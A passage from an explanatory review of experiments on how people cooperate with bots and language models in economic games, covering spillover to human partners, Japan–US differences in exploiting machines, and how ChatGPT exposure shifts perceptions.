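In the 2024 survey, participants could change their answers to follow ChatGPT's supposed advice, so their habits can be compared with their behavior. How often they used chatbots had no clear effect on whether they followed the advice. Those who used digital assistants more followed it more often, by about three percentage points per step of use. Those who used social AI more followed it less often, by about two points per step, even though they thought ChatGPT was more conscious. Thinking ChatGPT is conscious is also different from thinking it has intentions, and neither belief guarantees cooperation.

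This shows why people's ratings of ChatGPT's mind can't be used to measure cooperation. A person may think that a chatbot has feelings and still doubt that it knows the population of Colombia. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same belief might make her feel worse about exploiting the chatbot, which would raise cooperation, or make her worry that it could be vindictive.

Everyday use could also change cooperation without changing what people think about the model's mind. A regular user has seen ChatGPT help with almost anything she asks, so she might expect it to cooperate. That expectation would encourage her to cooperate in the stag hunt, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it could just as easily encourage her to exploit the model. To separate these effects, researchers would have to record people's usage habits before the game, ask whether they expect the model to cooperate and whether they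 think it intends to, and then look at their choices. *When Trust Collides* can't compare users with non-users, because all 30 of its participants had used language models before.

### From one partner to the next

People also learn from the game itself and may apply what they learn to someone else. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this with 4,171 Americans across two experiments between October 2023 and February 2024. Each participant played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner and then ten rounds with a new one.

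Half the participants read that their first partner was a human, and half that it was a bot. It was always a simple program, not a language model, and it followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or play tit-for-tat. The second partner was nearly always a real person, and participants knew this. In the first experiment, that person had previously faced the same kind of partner as the participant. In the second, the researchers paired people regardless of their earlier experience.

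Participants cooperated less with the supposed bots than with the supposed humans, even though both followed the same strategies. Those who had just played with a supposed bot also cooperated less with the new human partner. The first partner's strategy mattered too, about equally for supposed humans and supposed bots.

Harrell and Traeger report these effects as odds ratios. To make them easier to compare, the table converts them into probabilities. It assumes that a person would otherwise have a 50% chance of cooperating with the new partner early in the second game, and shows what that chance becomes with each effect.

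| What differed about the first partner | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled a bot instead of a human** | 32% | 43% |
| **Always cooperated instead of choosing at random** | 65% | 62% |
| **Played tit-for-tat instead of choosing at random** | 76% | 66% |

A good experience with a bot could more than offset the effect of knowing it was a bot. By the same calculation, someone who had played with a tit-for-tat bot had about a 60% chance of cooperating with the new person, compared with 50% for someone who had played with a randomly choosing partner they believed was human. The chance would have been higher still for someone who believed their tit-for-tat partner was human.

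In the first experiment, the benefits of a tit-for-tat or always cooperative partner did not appear to fade over the ten rounds with the new person. In the second, the effect of a tit-for-tat partner disappeared by about the fifth round, and that of an always cooperative partner by about the third. The benefits may have lasted longer in the first experiment because both players had met the same kind of partner and could reinforce each other's cooperation. In both experiments, a partner who always defected made no difference at first, but after a few rounds people who had met one cooperated less than those whose partner had chosen at random.

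Retaliation may explain why tit-for-tat helped more than unconditional cooperation, and may also explain why GPT-5.2 did better than Wang and colleagues' cooperative agent. Harrell and Traeger didn't test this explanation.

The researchers suggest that playing with a bot reduces empathy, and that the reduction carries over to the next person. In the second experiment, before the game began, they asked participants how compassionate they felt towards their first partner and how hard they were trying to see things from its perspective. People reported less empathy when they were about to play with a bot, and those who reported less empathy cooperated less with the human they played with next. Controlling for empathy reduced the effect of the bot label by about a third, leaving most of it unexplained. The researchers also didn't assign empathy at random, so people who felt little empathy towards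 their first partner may be less cooperative with everyone.

Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. In the first experiment, participants who had met a bot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was a real person, so they may have cooperated less because they thought they were playing another bot. In the second experiment, there was no such difference in suspicion, but the label still reduced cooperation by a smaller amount.

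The size of the effect also depends on a debatable choice in the analysis. Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how much each participant had cooperated in the first game, as a baseline. But by then people had met their first partner, and both the label and the strategy had influenced how they played. The adjusted figures therefore leave out any effect that came from people getting into the habit of cooperating or defecting.

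Experience can also carry over in the other direction. Niszczota and colleagues' participants cooperated more with a language model after playing with a human. Harrell and Traeger point out that a system that can talk, such as ChatGPT, might have a different effect from their silent bots. They didn't measure people's previous experience with AI, so we can't tell from their results whether ten rounds with another machine affect daily chatbot users less.

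### Japan and the United States

To test whether cultural ideas about machines affect how people cooperate with them, Karpus and colleagues repeated their 2021 experiment with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the original American participants. As before, the machine was a simple program that cooperated about as often as people did, and nobody received its earnings.

| | Japan, human partner | Japan, machine partner | US, human partner | US, machine partner |
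|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |
| **Trust game, first player** | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| **Trust game, second player** | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated with a machine 13 percentage points less than with a human, while Japanese participants cooperated about equally with both. Participants' expectations of their partner don't explain this difference between the countries. In Japan, 48% expected a human to cooperate and 45% expected the machine to. Among those who expected cooperation, 73% cooperated with the human and 70% with the machine. Japanese participants were less confident than Americans when they predicted that the machine would cooperate, yet they were more willing to cooperate with it.

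The second player's behavior in the trust game is stronger evidence of a difference between the countries than the prisoner's dilemma results. In that role, the gap between human and machine partners was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). The corresponding test in the prisoner's dilemma, among people who expected cooperation, was not significant (p = 0.33), although the numbers look striking.

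Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, but their results support only the claim that it is weaker there. The ten-point gap in the trust game could be real. For the two games combined, they calculated that the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap as large as the one they observed.

### Why the countries might differ

Guilt is the explanation that the experiment has direct evidence for. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited a cooperative machine reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5) than a machine, whereas Japanese participants felt about equally guilty about both. After mutual cooperation, Japanese participants used the ends of the scale as readily as Americans did, so the difference in guilt wasn't simply due to a reluctance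 to choose extreme answers.

If Japanese participants expected to feel as guilty about betraying a machine as about betraying a person, they would cooperate equally with both. But, as in the earlier American experiments, participants rated their guilt only after the game, so the ratings can't prove that guilt influenced their choices.

The source of the guilt is less certain. Some researchers point to animism and to a Buddhist belief that objects can have souls. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, and more willing to judge them morally. But in their own study, participants' religiosity made no systematic difference to how they treated humans and machines. This is some evidence against a religious explanation, although people can absorb such beliefs about objects without calling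 themselves religious.

A review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea had more exposure to robots than people in Western countries but viewed them less positively, possibly because they had more realistic expectations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure makes people like robots and therefore cooperate with them. People may feel that it is wrong to cheat robots even if they don't like them.

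Karpus and colleagues also suggest that Japanese participants may care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the machine's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues found that Americans were much more generous to a machine when a person received its money, which is consistent with the second explanation.

The translation may have encouraged such thoughts. The English instructions described the machine as sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions and aware of the points that both players could earn. The Japanese text said that it cared about the outcomes, and referred to the "bonuses" that the participant and the AI could each earn. A reader of the Japanese could more easily conclude that the machine wanted something and stood to gain money. The researchers checked key passages by translating them back with Google Translate,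 which could easily miss such a difference. Giving Americans a closer translation of the Japanese text would show whether the wording mattered.

People in Japan don't always treat machines and humans alike. In a later bargaining experiment by Fu and colleagues at the University of Osaka, participants offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered a human. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiment, because the game was different and the language model bargained for ten rounds, but it does make generalising about Japan risky.

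The difference doesn't hold between East and West in general either. Chinese students in Wang and colleagues' study exploited a cooperative agent, and Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in China thought it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than a human-driven one.

### Samples from before ChatGPT

The Japanese participants played between June and August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. When they read that their partner was an AI, they had to imagine it from films, factory robots or the voice assistant on their phone. A participant told the same thing today may think of a chatbot they used that morning.

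People became familiar with chatbots quickly. *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* covers three studies from the first half of 2023. The share of participants who reported exposure to language models such as ChatGPT was 30% in January, 73% in April, and 63% in May and June. By the summer of 2024, the typical participant in Colombatto and colleagues' American survey used a chatbot about once a week.

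Participants in the 2023 studies found it more plausible that an AI had made a favourable judgement about competence than one about morality, and this pattern didn't change significantly as ChatGPT became better known. People may have learned what chatbots can do faster than they revised their ideas about whether a machine can be good or bad.

However, exposure to ChatGPT can change how people see another chatbot. *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* compares people who used MIBot, a chatbot that encourages smokers to quit, before and after ChatGPT's release. The later users were less satisfied with it and found it less empathetic. The two groups were different people using it at different times, so ChatGPT may not be the only reason. But it makes sense that a chatbot that seemed understanding in 2022 would seem less so to people who had since used a better one.

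The later users who knew ChatGPT well were harder to please, but they also wrote longer replies to MIBot, and their belief in the importance of quitting increased more. Familiarity may therefore help people get more out of a chatbot even as it makes them more critical.

An old result from these games might therefore not hold even if researchers repeated the experiment with the same program. A silent program that cooperates 49% of the time could seem less like a mind to people who are used to fluent conversation. But the label "AI" might also lead them to credit the program with abilities they have seen in ChatGPT, as the angry participants in *When Trust Collides* may have done.

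*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* found that Generation Z saw language models as less human-like than average, by about one point on a 25-point scale, while Millennials and Baby Boomers saw them as slightly more human-like. These differences are small, and they are between generations, not between heavy and light users. Barak and Costa-Gomes, Wang and colleagues, and several others tested university students, most of whom belong to Generation Z, so their participants may have been a little less inclined than older people to see the chatbot as human-like.
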